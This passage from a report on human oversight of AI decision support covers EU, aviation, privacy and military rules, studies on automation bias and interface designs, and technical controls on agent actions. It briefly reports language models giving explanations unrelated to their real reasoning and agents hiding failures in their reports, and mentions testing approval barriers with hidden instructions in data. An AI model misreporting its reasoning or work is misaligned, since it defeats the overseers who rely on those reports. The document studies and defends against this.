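- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The clause on over-reliance applies particularly to systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

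These duties require much more than a signature. A hospital would break them if it gave a junior nurse an approval button but no right to refuse. They are less clear on workload, because neither article sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of recommendations per person. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system in 20 seconds per case, but the Act contains no figure to support that.

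The AI Act's wording on automation bias is also weaker than it looks. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on suppliers, neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and creates a duty of awareness that is hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much either, since planted errors lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan even though they had AI training. A supplier could meet the duty by putting a warning in the manual, even if the warning didn't change anyone's decisions.

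If software identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature, the Act bars the organisation from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border control and asylum. Article 14 doesn't require the two reviewers to use different information, so both could rely on the same file and miss an error it doesn't reveal.

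None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety certification, such as many medical devices.

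Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that buys a treatment-planning system in 2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 14 for it. The exemption probably matters less for products built on language models, because developers tend to change them often.

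The same regulation weakened an existing duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include software that sorts emergency calls or triages emergency patients. They do not include systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so Article 14 does not apply to a purely military planning tool. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, which probably excludes much of the software that advises security analysts.

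Grid software is harder to classify. It is high-risk if it is a "safety component" in the management of the electricity supply. The 2026 regulation defines this as a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Software that only assists users or optimises performance doesn't serve a safety function. A supplier might describe a tool that ranks switching plans as an aid to efficiency, but a regulator could reasonably consider it a safety component, because an operator who follows a bad plan could black out a hospital.

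The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, say that a supplier can't make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The American approach to medical software is nearly the opposite, because a person's ability to review the recommendation helps exempt the software from regulation.

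The Act makes an exception, set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, for listed systems that pose no significant risk, including because they don't materially influence a decision. A tool that corrects the formatting of a finished report might qualify, but a tool that recommends a course of action is meant to influence the decision. According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat several connected agents as one system. If the final guidelines keep this approach, a company couldn't avoid the rules by selling the agent that gathers data separately from the agent that ranks the plans.

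### Aviation's levels of AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't apply directly to civil aviation, which has its own safety rules. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation law. The EU made a similar arrangement for machinery in 2026, so machinery law will protect factory operators.

In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out how it intends to assess AI. The paper's classification resembles the four stages of automation described at the start, but it also specifies how much authority the user keeps.

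| EASA level | What the AI does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps choose a decision or action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions as the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person when necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

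An analytic tool would be at level 1A, and a system that recommends a new route to a controller would be at level 1B. EASA expects developers to meet design objectives on matters such as explanations and workload, and more objectives apply at higher levels. This approach has a practical advantage over a general requirement for human oversight, because the developer must state who has authority before anyone can assess the design. But the "full" authority in the table is formal, and a controller with 20 aircraft on her screen may have no time to use it.

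The concept paper isn't law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this work, its first regulatory proposal on AI.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

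In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, European data-protection authorities said that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. They thus rejected the apparent meaning of "solely", which would exclude every system that only recommends. Under that reading, a company could let software make the choice, have an employee click "approve" and argue that a human had decided.

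The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score that predicted how likely she was to repay it. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete incorrect data. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

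The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that the woman would lose her protection if Article 22 covered only the bank's final step, because SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

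This is the closest any of these rules comes to distinguishing formal from real authority. It means an organisation can't rely on the employee at the end of the process if the software upstream effectively determines the result. For example, a hospital might use a score to choose which patients get a scarce treatment. If its staff almost never depart from the score, the supplier of the score may already have made a decision under Article 22, even if the hospital's procedures give doctors the final word.

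The judgment doesn't define how strong the reliance has to be. A high acceptance rate is relevant but doesn't by itself prove that staff deferred to the score. An organisation could strengthen its case by showing that staff consulted other evidence and sometimes changed the result because of it.

In a February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, the court added that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision, and that a complex formula isn't enough. But Article 22 protects individuals only from decisions about them, so it gives a household no right to challenge a switching plan that cuts power to the whole district. The GDPR also doesn't cover military operations.

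### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop for every strike. It also requires realistic testing and training, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

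Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, suggests targets or ranks courses of action. They think policymakers have neglected such software because those policymakers assume it preserves human judgement as long as a person orders the strike. In their memo, written after the Iran war began, they describe this as the Pentagon's current policy.

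The directive does cover some targeting recommendations. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out or prioritise potential targets for an operator, but the same function falls outside the definition if it runs on a separate planning platform. For example, the directive covers the software when a missile launcher highlights three vehicles on its own screen, but not when the launcher receives coordinates that an officer chose from a ranked list in a headquarters, although software has narrowed the choice in both cases. The Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for all its AI in 2020, including a duty to exercise appropriate judgement and care, but these are too general to determine what an officer must check.

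Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive in four ways:

- Name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI suggested the target or recommended lethal force.
- Require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process.
- Keep logs and a readable record of the system's reasoning.
- Require lawyers to review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they would a new weapon.

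The second proposal would be the most demanding, but it may be feasible. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day. Three eight-minute reviews of each target would take 136 hours of work a day, or 17 people on eight-hour shifts. On the first day, when US forces struck about 1,000 targets, the reviews would have taken 50 people. These numbers are illustrative, and a thorough check could take hours instead of minutes. Still, a military able to carry out such a campaign could probably hire many more reviewers if a rule required it.

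The proposal to name one accountable person could turn a junior officer into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The proposal would be fairer if that person also had the power to slow the process down. The reasoning record would help only if it were accurate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could make accurate records a condition of purchase, but no developer can yet guarantee them.

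### Commanders' duties in an attack

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whether or not an AI system recommended the target. Its main rules on precautions are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, refrain from attacks in which the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

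The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts many of these duties as customary law, which binds all states. The protocol requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian if its use is in doubt. The Pentagon moved closer to this position in a 2023 revision of its law-of-war manual, instructing commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

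These duties require more of the person than any of the product rules do. A commander can't meet them just by signing off on a recommendation, because she has to verify the target and weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and no law allows her to transfer that responsibility to software. The recommendation can still be part of the verification. How much more she has to do depends on what is feasible, which states generally interpret as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time. A confidence score might be enough if her own troops are under fire, but that is hard to argue if a drone overhead could send a new image in two minutes and nothing prevents her from waiting.

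Courts also judge a commander by the information reasonably available to her when she acted, not by what emerged later. This is fair to individuals, but it means that an officer who approves a strike based on an outdated record, as in Minab, may have acted reasonably if nothing on the screen gave reason to doubt it.

But the duty to take precautions also falls on planners. A headquarters that knows its records are old, or that sets a pace at which nobody can check them, has made verification less feasible by its own choices. There is a good case that it can't then use lack of time as an excuse, although courts have rarely had to decide such questions.

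### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. He found that they generally depend on people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as recognising a wrong recommendation and overriding it without also rejecting good ones. More seriously, he argues that the policies can make matters worse. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can point to the official who reviews each case. The public may then accept a system it would otherwise have rejected, and the official takes the blame if something goes wrong.

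Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could refuse approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach as a promising alternative for the EU.

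Defenders of oversight rules accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that lawmakers should design oversight assuming that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. For example, overseers might have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide some matters collectively, while others check their work. Crootof, Kaminski and Price object in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that laws often put a person in the loop without specifying her role. A person correcting errors needs time and expertise, while one hearing a patient's objections needs the power to change the outcome. Crootof and her colleagues would keep the person but have the law regulate her and the machine as one system.

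A legal duty can also be useful even when oversight is imperfect. It gives an employee grounds to refuse an impossible workload and a court something to enforce. In the SCHUFA judgment, for example, the judges applied a rule about automated decisions even though a bank had formally made the final decision.

Green's criticism applies most strongly where the presence of a person reduces other safeguards. The FDA's exemption has this effect, since software that a doctor can supposedly review may never face the agency's tests of safety and effectiveness. The gap in Directive 3000.09 has a similar effect if, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue, officials left it open because a human still orders the strike. The criticism is weaker against the AI Act, which also sets requirements for high-risk systems on accuracy, data quality and risk management. Human oversight under the Act is partly meant to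 deal with the risks that remain. Until December 2027 at the earliest, though, suppliers don't have to meet those other requirements either.

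## How can recommendations be presented so that the person still decides?

People judge a recommendation more independently if they see the evidence, or commit to their own view, before they see the system's answer. This usually takes longer, and they may reject more good advice. Many systems instead show the answer first, with a written explanation beside it. That may satisfy a legal duty to make recommendations reviewable, but it often doesn't help people find mistakes. With one design, people and software together did better than either alone, but only because people were limited to the actions the software allowed.

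### Why an explanation isn't enough

Suppose a system recommends reconnecting the lines at a substation, with the explanation that this will cut the load on the threatened line to 80% of its limit. The operator can check that figure in the loading table within seconds. If the explanation is instead that the plan offers the best balance of cost and risk among 300 candidates, she would have to redo much of the analysis to check it. Accepting the plan is much quicker, and the explanation makes doing so feel justified.

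*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier research finding that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A useful explanation therefore points to something the operator can verify quickly, preferably in a source outside the system.

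The explanation may also be untrue, because the reasons a language model gives may not be what led to its recommendation. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models of the time multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to pick A on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern.

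Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can produce explanations that don't reflect what drove their actions, or reports that conceal failures. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An operator who studies an agent's explanation may learn only that it is well argued. She could learn more by changing the fact it relies on and running the system again. If a plan was supposedly chosen because of strong winds, but the system still ranks it first with no wind, she has good reason to doubt the explanation.

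### Judging first and seeing the advice second

The simplest way to protect an operator's judgement is to have her record her own plan before she sees the system's recommendation. She then can't anchor on the system's answer, and any disagreement between the two is visible.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier tests of whether people should see the AI's answer before or after making their own judgement. People who saw the answer first were faster and more confident, but they anchored on it more often. Judging first helped people resist wrong recommendations, although one study found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders. Radiologists who read X-rays before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

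Having a view beforehand is only partial protection, since most analysts in the coin-flip trial who had already stated a preference switched when the agent disagreed. It also makes the operator do the work the system was meant to save. An officer without time to draft a plan could still list the outcomes she would refuse to accept, then check the recommendation against them.

### Making people pause

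A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of a recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three versions with a forcing function, participants had to ask for the suggestion, wait for it or make their own choice first.

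| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the pause more than tripled the share of participants who found the right ingredient, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. The pause didn't improve accuracy across all the meals, perhaps because people did worse with it when the AI was right. I estimate that drop at about five percentage points, assuming a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

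Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric decisions about a person's risk of violence. They worked particularly badly for people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts about multi-step plans, a setting closer to that of agents. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third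 did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group did worse than the group with no prompt, with less than half the odds of giving correct feedback. Participants still considered the "what if" prompts more helpful. The study gives little support for adding a reflection box to every recommendation, and the evidence on repeated drug alerts suggests that operators would soon learn to click through it.

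### Evidence in place of an answer

Tim Miller proposed a more thorough change, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software can rule out unlikely options but doesn't have to recommend one. The person chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. A doctor who suspects sepsis would see which signs support that diagnosis and which count against it, and could then check the evidence for heart failure in the same way.

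Le and colleagues built a version that calculates the weight of each piece of evidence:

weight = log [ P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | any other hypothesis) ]

For example, suppose 80% of patients with sepsis have a fever, compared with 20% of similar patients without it. The ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4, so a fever supports sepsis. If 30% of the patients with sepsis and 60% of the others have normal blood pressure, the ratio is 0.5 and the weight is about −0.7. Together, the two signs add up to 0.7, which doubles the odds of sepsis. (Adding the weights assumes that the signs are independent. Two signs with the same cause would count twice.)

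In Le and colleagues' main experiment, 302 people judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The researchers chose houses so that the model's prediction was wrong for half of them.

| What people saw | Made the model's choice when it was wrong | Made a different choice when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% |
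| Evidence for and against every answer | 53% | 24% |

All three groups took about 18 minutes, and the group that saw the evidence for every answer had the best scores for accuracy and confidence combined. But that advantage depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with showing a recommendation, showing all the evidence led people to accept about 21 fewer of every 100 wrong predictions and reject about 7 more of every 100 right ones. If those rates stayed the same, the two effects would cancel out when 24% of predictions were wrong. With a more reliable model, showing the recommendation would lead to fewer of these mistakes in total. Showing the evidence could still be better where accepting a wrong prediction does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

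People can also misjudge evidence that looks convincing. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

In another test, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 personal characteristics. Some participants could click to see the evidence for and against a high income. These participants didn't make significantly better estimates, and they engaged with the evidence only superficially.

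Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured how much evidence people require before they accept a conclusion. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some had recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The researchers calculated each person's threshold with a formula from signal detection theory:

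c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes the person accepted, and F is the share of false themes she accepted. Z converts each share to a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower *c* means she accepts a theme on less evidence.

A recommendation lowered people's threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI. Adding an explanation and signs of uncertainty lowered it by 0.34, although designers usually add these features to make people more careful. Showing only evidence didn't significantly change the threshold compared with no AI. But people took 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation, and accuracy was similar in every group. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

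A lower threshold isn't always worse. The baseline in this task was very cautious, at 1.16 on a scale where 0 is neutral. A doctor who waits for too much evidence of sepsis can lose a patient. The change matters most where accepting a false match is far worse than missing a real one, as in targeting. An officer could approve strikes on weaker evidence without her commander seeing any drop in her overall accuracy.

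Evaluative AI is still mostly a research programme. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose that several models should argue for and against each hypothesis in a formal structure that people can contest. The paper sets out a position and a long-term agenda, and reports no experiment. Tests of evaluative AI so far have also been limited to questions of fact, such as the price of a house. Choosing a course of action also requires judging which outcome is better.

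### Several options with visible weights

The software can leave that judgement to the operator by showing her several plans and the weights used to rank them. In the earlier grid example, the plan that shuts down a factory ranks first only if the weight on safety is above about 0.57. The screen could show this threshold and let her adjust the weight with a slider to see when the order changes. It could also include the compromise plan, which a weighted sum never ranks first.

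The options have to differ substantially. Three versions of redispatch that vary by a few megawatts give the operator little to decide, so the software might have to offer at least one plan of each kind, such as switching, redispatch and cutting demand.

Le and colleagues suggest something similar for evidence, multiplying the weight of each piece by a number that reflects how important the expert thinks that piece is. A doctor looking at a picture of a mole could set the importance of dense hair to zero if the model treats hair as a sign of cancer. They didn't test this feature. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people could check and steer an AI's data analysis better when the tool divided the analysis into goals and assumptions they could edit. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, and the sepsis experiment found no significant benefit from showing physicians several options.

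Adjustable weights also let the operator move the slider until her favourite plan comes first. As with organ transplants, the people entitled to make the value judgement may not be those on shift. The organisation could let her try any weights she likes but act only on those within a range it has approved.

### Narrowing the choice

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes the actions an AI agent scores poorly, so the person must choose from the rest. Because people are bad at knowing when to trust an AI, the system is designed so that they don't have to.

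They tested it in a game about a forest fire. The map has 100 squares, each healthy, burning or burnt. On every turn, the player puts out the fire in one burning square. The other fires can then spread to neighbouring squares, more easily where the trees are dense, and each burns out after three turns. The player tries to keep as many squares healthy as possible. Choosing well is hard because the best square to put out now depends on where the fire will go several turns later.

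On each turn, the system takes the following steps:

1. An AI agent gives every burning square a score, which estimates how well the game will go if the player puts out that fire now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent learned to make these estimates in 150,000 practice games.
2. The software rescales the scores so that the best square has 1 and the worst has 0.
3. It adds a small random amount to every score except the best.
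4. It keeps the best square and any other whose score is now within a margin, ε, of the best.
5. It fades out the remaining squares, and the player chooses one of those still available.

In symbols, the software keeps an action *a* if:

q(a) + W ≥ q(best) − ε

Here q is the rescaled score and W is the random amount. The margin determines how much freedom the player has. Suppose five burning squares have scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.91, 0.60 and 0. Ignoring the random amount, the player would have these choices:

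| Margin (ε) | Lowest score allowed | Squares to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

At 0 the AI makes the decision, and at 1 the player has complete freedom. The margin also adapts to the situation. If one square is clearly the best, the player may have no choice, but if ten squares have similar scores, all ten stay available.

A learning algorithm then finds the best margin. It belongs to a family called bandit algorithms, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each possible margin is like a machine with an unknown average payout, and playing a game with that margin is like pulling the lever once. The algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and has people play several games with the margin at the middle of each. It drops an interval if:

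best average − this interval's average > (2 + L/2) × length of the interval

L is a limit on how quickly results can change as the margin changes. The algorithm halves the surviving intervals, plays more games at each new midpoint, and repeats until its budget of games runs out. It can drop a whole interval after testing only the middle because similar margins produce similar results, which Straitouri and colleagues prove for their system. The proof relies on the random amount in step 3. Without it, a tiny change in the margin could abruptly add or remove a square.

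In the experiment, 1,600 people each played ten games, with margins ranging from 0 to 1. Players did best at a margin of about 0.1, where their average result was 29.65% better than that of unaided players and 2.31% better than that of the AI agent alone. The researchers measured results by the number of squares that caught fire, so the percentages are best read as reductions in damage. The improvement over the AI is small but statistically significant. It is notable because adding a person usually makes results worse when the AI is much better than unaided people, as it was here.

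In this design, a margin of 1 reproduces unaided play, and a margin near 0 nearly reproduces the AI's play. If the algorithm finds the best margin between them, the average result can't be much worse than either. This guarantee applies only to averages, and only as long as the people, the AI and the task stay the same.

The main objection is that the software still decides which options the person can choose. A player who believes that a faded square is the right one can't choose it. An operator under the same restriction wouldn't have final authority, because she could choose from a short list but not reject it. The harm would be greatest when she knows something the software doesn't. If a repair crew is working at a substation, every plan within the margin might use that substation, while the safe plan has a low score. Straitouri and colleagues' mathematical model allows for such knowledge,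 such as what a doctor learns by talking to a patient. But in the game, the AI agent worked from the same map as the players, so the experiment didn't test how much people lose when the software is missing an important fact.

An obvious remedy is a button that reveals the excluded actions, though it might remove some of the benefit. In an earlier experiment on classifying images, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) found that people did better when they had to choose from the software's set than when they could go outside it. In an operational setting, the best compromise is probably to let operators go outside the set but make doing so slower, for example by asking them for the fact that the software lacks. They would then go outside it on a hunch less often, but could still refuse the software's recommendations.

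Tuning the margin would also be difficult outside a game. The researchers ran the tuning algorithm on recorded results after people had played. In one run that found the best margin, the algorithm could use up to 30,000 games. No hospital could test different margins on 30,000 patients, and many operational settings have no agreed score to optimise. A margin chosen for the best average could also exclude the only action that would prevent a rare disaster. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game, that a different margin for each situation might work better, and that high-stakes uses would need additional provisions for safety and fairness.

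### Referring the hard cases

Another way to divide the work is for the system to state how confident it is and refer uncertain cases to a person. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2023) that showed people the AI's recommendation only when it was more likely to be right. In the other cases, they saw an explanation but no answer. This reduced their reliance on the AI when it was wrong. He also cites research by Cresswell and colleagues (2024) in which the software listed the most likely answers instead of a single one, with longer lists indicating greater uncertainty. People classified images more accurately with these lists.

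Some health services already use referral. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India that passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. The bot then adds the reply to its knowledge base.

Referral can give reviewers more time for difficult cases. Suppose reviewers have 8 minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations and catch half of the 50 that are flawed. If the system refers only the 200 cases it is least sure about, they have 40 minutes for each. If those 200 include 35 of the flawed recommendations, reviewers must catch 25 of them, or 71%, to do as well as before. If the 200 include only 20 flawed recommendations, reviewers will catch fewer than before even if they find all 20.

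This approach therefore works only if the system is uncertain when it is wrong. Outdated information can make it confidently wrong, because a ten-year-old record of a building may be clear and complete but out of date. The other 800 recommendations also need a decision, and if nobody approves them individually, no human is in the loop for them.

### A physician who must sign off

In 2025, Vedadi and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a version of AMIE, Google's experimental AI for talking with patients. It takes a patient's history and drafts a plan but may not give medical advice. A physician has to authorise the diagnosis and treatment before the patient receives them.

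The AI first asks the patient about symptoms by text, develops possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. A third writes a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician then sees the full transcript, the note and the message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

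The researchers tested the system with actors in 60 simulated cases. For comparison, less experienced doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same rules. Experienced physicians reviewed all the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had handled them. They approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Reviewing a case took them about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation.

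Independent evaluators rated the AI's notes and diagnoses above those of both human groups, but physician review added little. The physicians' edits improved the AI's diagnosis in 6.7% of cases and made it worse in 21.7%. The evaluators also judged that the physicians had edited 43.3% of the messages to patients inappropriately. The physicians did consistently correct details the AI had made up, some of which could have mattered. In one case, the AI missed pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

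The transcript is an important strength of the design because it lets the physician check the note against what the patient said. But she sees the AI's conclusion before she has formed her own, and the AI has chosen all the questions. On average, it covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, more than either human group did. Still, the physician can't find the answer to a question that wasn't asked unless she contacts the patient. In interviews, the physicians wanted more ways to contact patients. They also found reviewing and editing hard work, partly because the AI's notes were long.

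These results may underestimate what trained reviewers can do. The physicians were new to the task, had not been trained to oversee an AI, and may have disagreed with the evaluators about what a good note should contain. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company.

A version of AMIE has since interviewed 100 real patients, up to five days before their urgent appointments at a Boston clinic (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if, for example, the AI might cause harm or the patient became distressed, but none had to. The AI's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. In a blinded comparison, its treatment plans were about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

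The patients' doctors received the transcript and the possible diagnoses before the appointment, but not the treatment plan, which the researchers kept for their own analysis. The doctors therefore chose the treatment themselves, without being influenced by the plan, but this meant the study did not test the approval step with real patients.

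## How can an organisation enforce human control and test that it works?

The most dependable controls don't rely on anyone paying attention. An organisation can withhold the technical means to carry out a plan, void an approval when the plan changes and limit how much the system can do. These measures prevent action without approval, but they can't ensure that reviewers think about what they approve. To learn whether reviewers catch mistakes, the organisation has to test them, for instance by planting errors. Airports have done this for years and have good records of the results. Most recommendations on staffing and record-keeping are based only on expert advice.

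### Keeping proposals and execution apart

A grid planning system needs to read forecasts and line loadings, but it doesn't need a password for the switches. A second, much simpler program can hold that password. A plan then goes through four steps:

1. The planning system writes out the whole plan, with every switch, its new position and the time of each operation.
2. An approval program calculates a fingerprint of that text, which engineers call a hash. Changing a single character produces a different hash.
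3. The operator reads the plan and approves it. Her approval contains the hash, her name and an expiry time.
4. The program with the password recalculates the hash. It proceeds only if the two hashes match, the approval is still valid and the plan stays within fixed limits.

If the planning system alters one switch after approval, the hashes no longer match and the operator has to review the plan again. The approval should also lapse if the facts change, for example if the forecast load on the line moves by more than 5%, because the plan may no longer suit the situation.

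The limits in step 4 might allow four switching operations an hour in one region, and none at a substation that feeds a hospital. They should apply to totals as well as single actions, because many small permitted actions can add up to a drastic one. A cap on approvals per person, based on the load formula given earlier, would keep the volume within what staff can check.

These methods are routine in computer security, and engineers don't need a trial to show that a program without the password can't open a switch. They should still attack the barrier to find its gaps. They can try altering a plan after approval, reusing an expired approval, exceeding a limit or hiding an instruction in the data, and every attempt should fail. The operator's screen is a likely weak point. If it shows only a language model's summary, she may misunderstand the plan she is approving even though the hashes match,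 so the screen should show the plan itself.

### Arca's agents can't move money

Arca, an American wealth manager, says it separates preparation from execution in this way. Its lead AI engineer, Aman Singh, describes the system in *Agents Prompt People*, an October 2026 interview with Latent Space. A task for one client can take up to ten days and pass between many people and agents, and a memory system records what has happened, what comes next and who is responsible. The agents analyse and propose, while a human adviser handles trades and every other movement of money. Singh calls the safety restrictions "fully deterministic", meaning ordinary code enforces them whatever the language model produces. This account comes from the company and is not an outside audit.

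Arca's agents do take some actions on their own. *Our Investment in Arca* (2026), an announcement by General Catalyst, one of the company's investors, says that they update records and open accounts. Arca therefore seems to require human control only over actions that put a client's money at risk.

In *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) praises the boundary because it doesn't depend on anyone staying attentive. He also sees two weaknesses. The adviser receives a finished plan, with the evidence already selected and the options ranked. And if the system controls when a person is called in, the adviser may never hear about a failure that it doesn't report.

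Arca's business model could give advisers time to check the work behind a finished plan. General Catalyst writes that advisers keep the last 5% to 10% of the work, and the founder hopes each will serve three to four times as many clients. With four times as many clients, an adviser would have a quarter of the former time for each, well above 10%. Advisers could spend the difference on checking, unless the company gives them even more clients.

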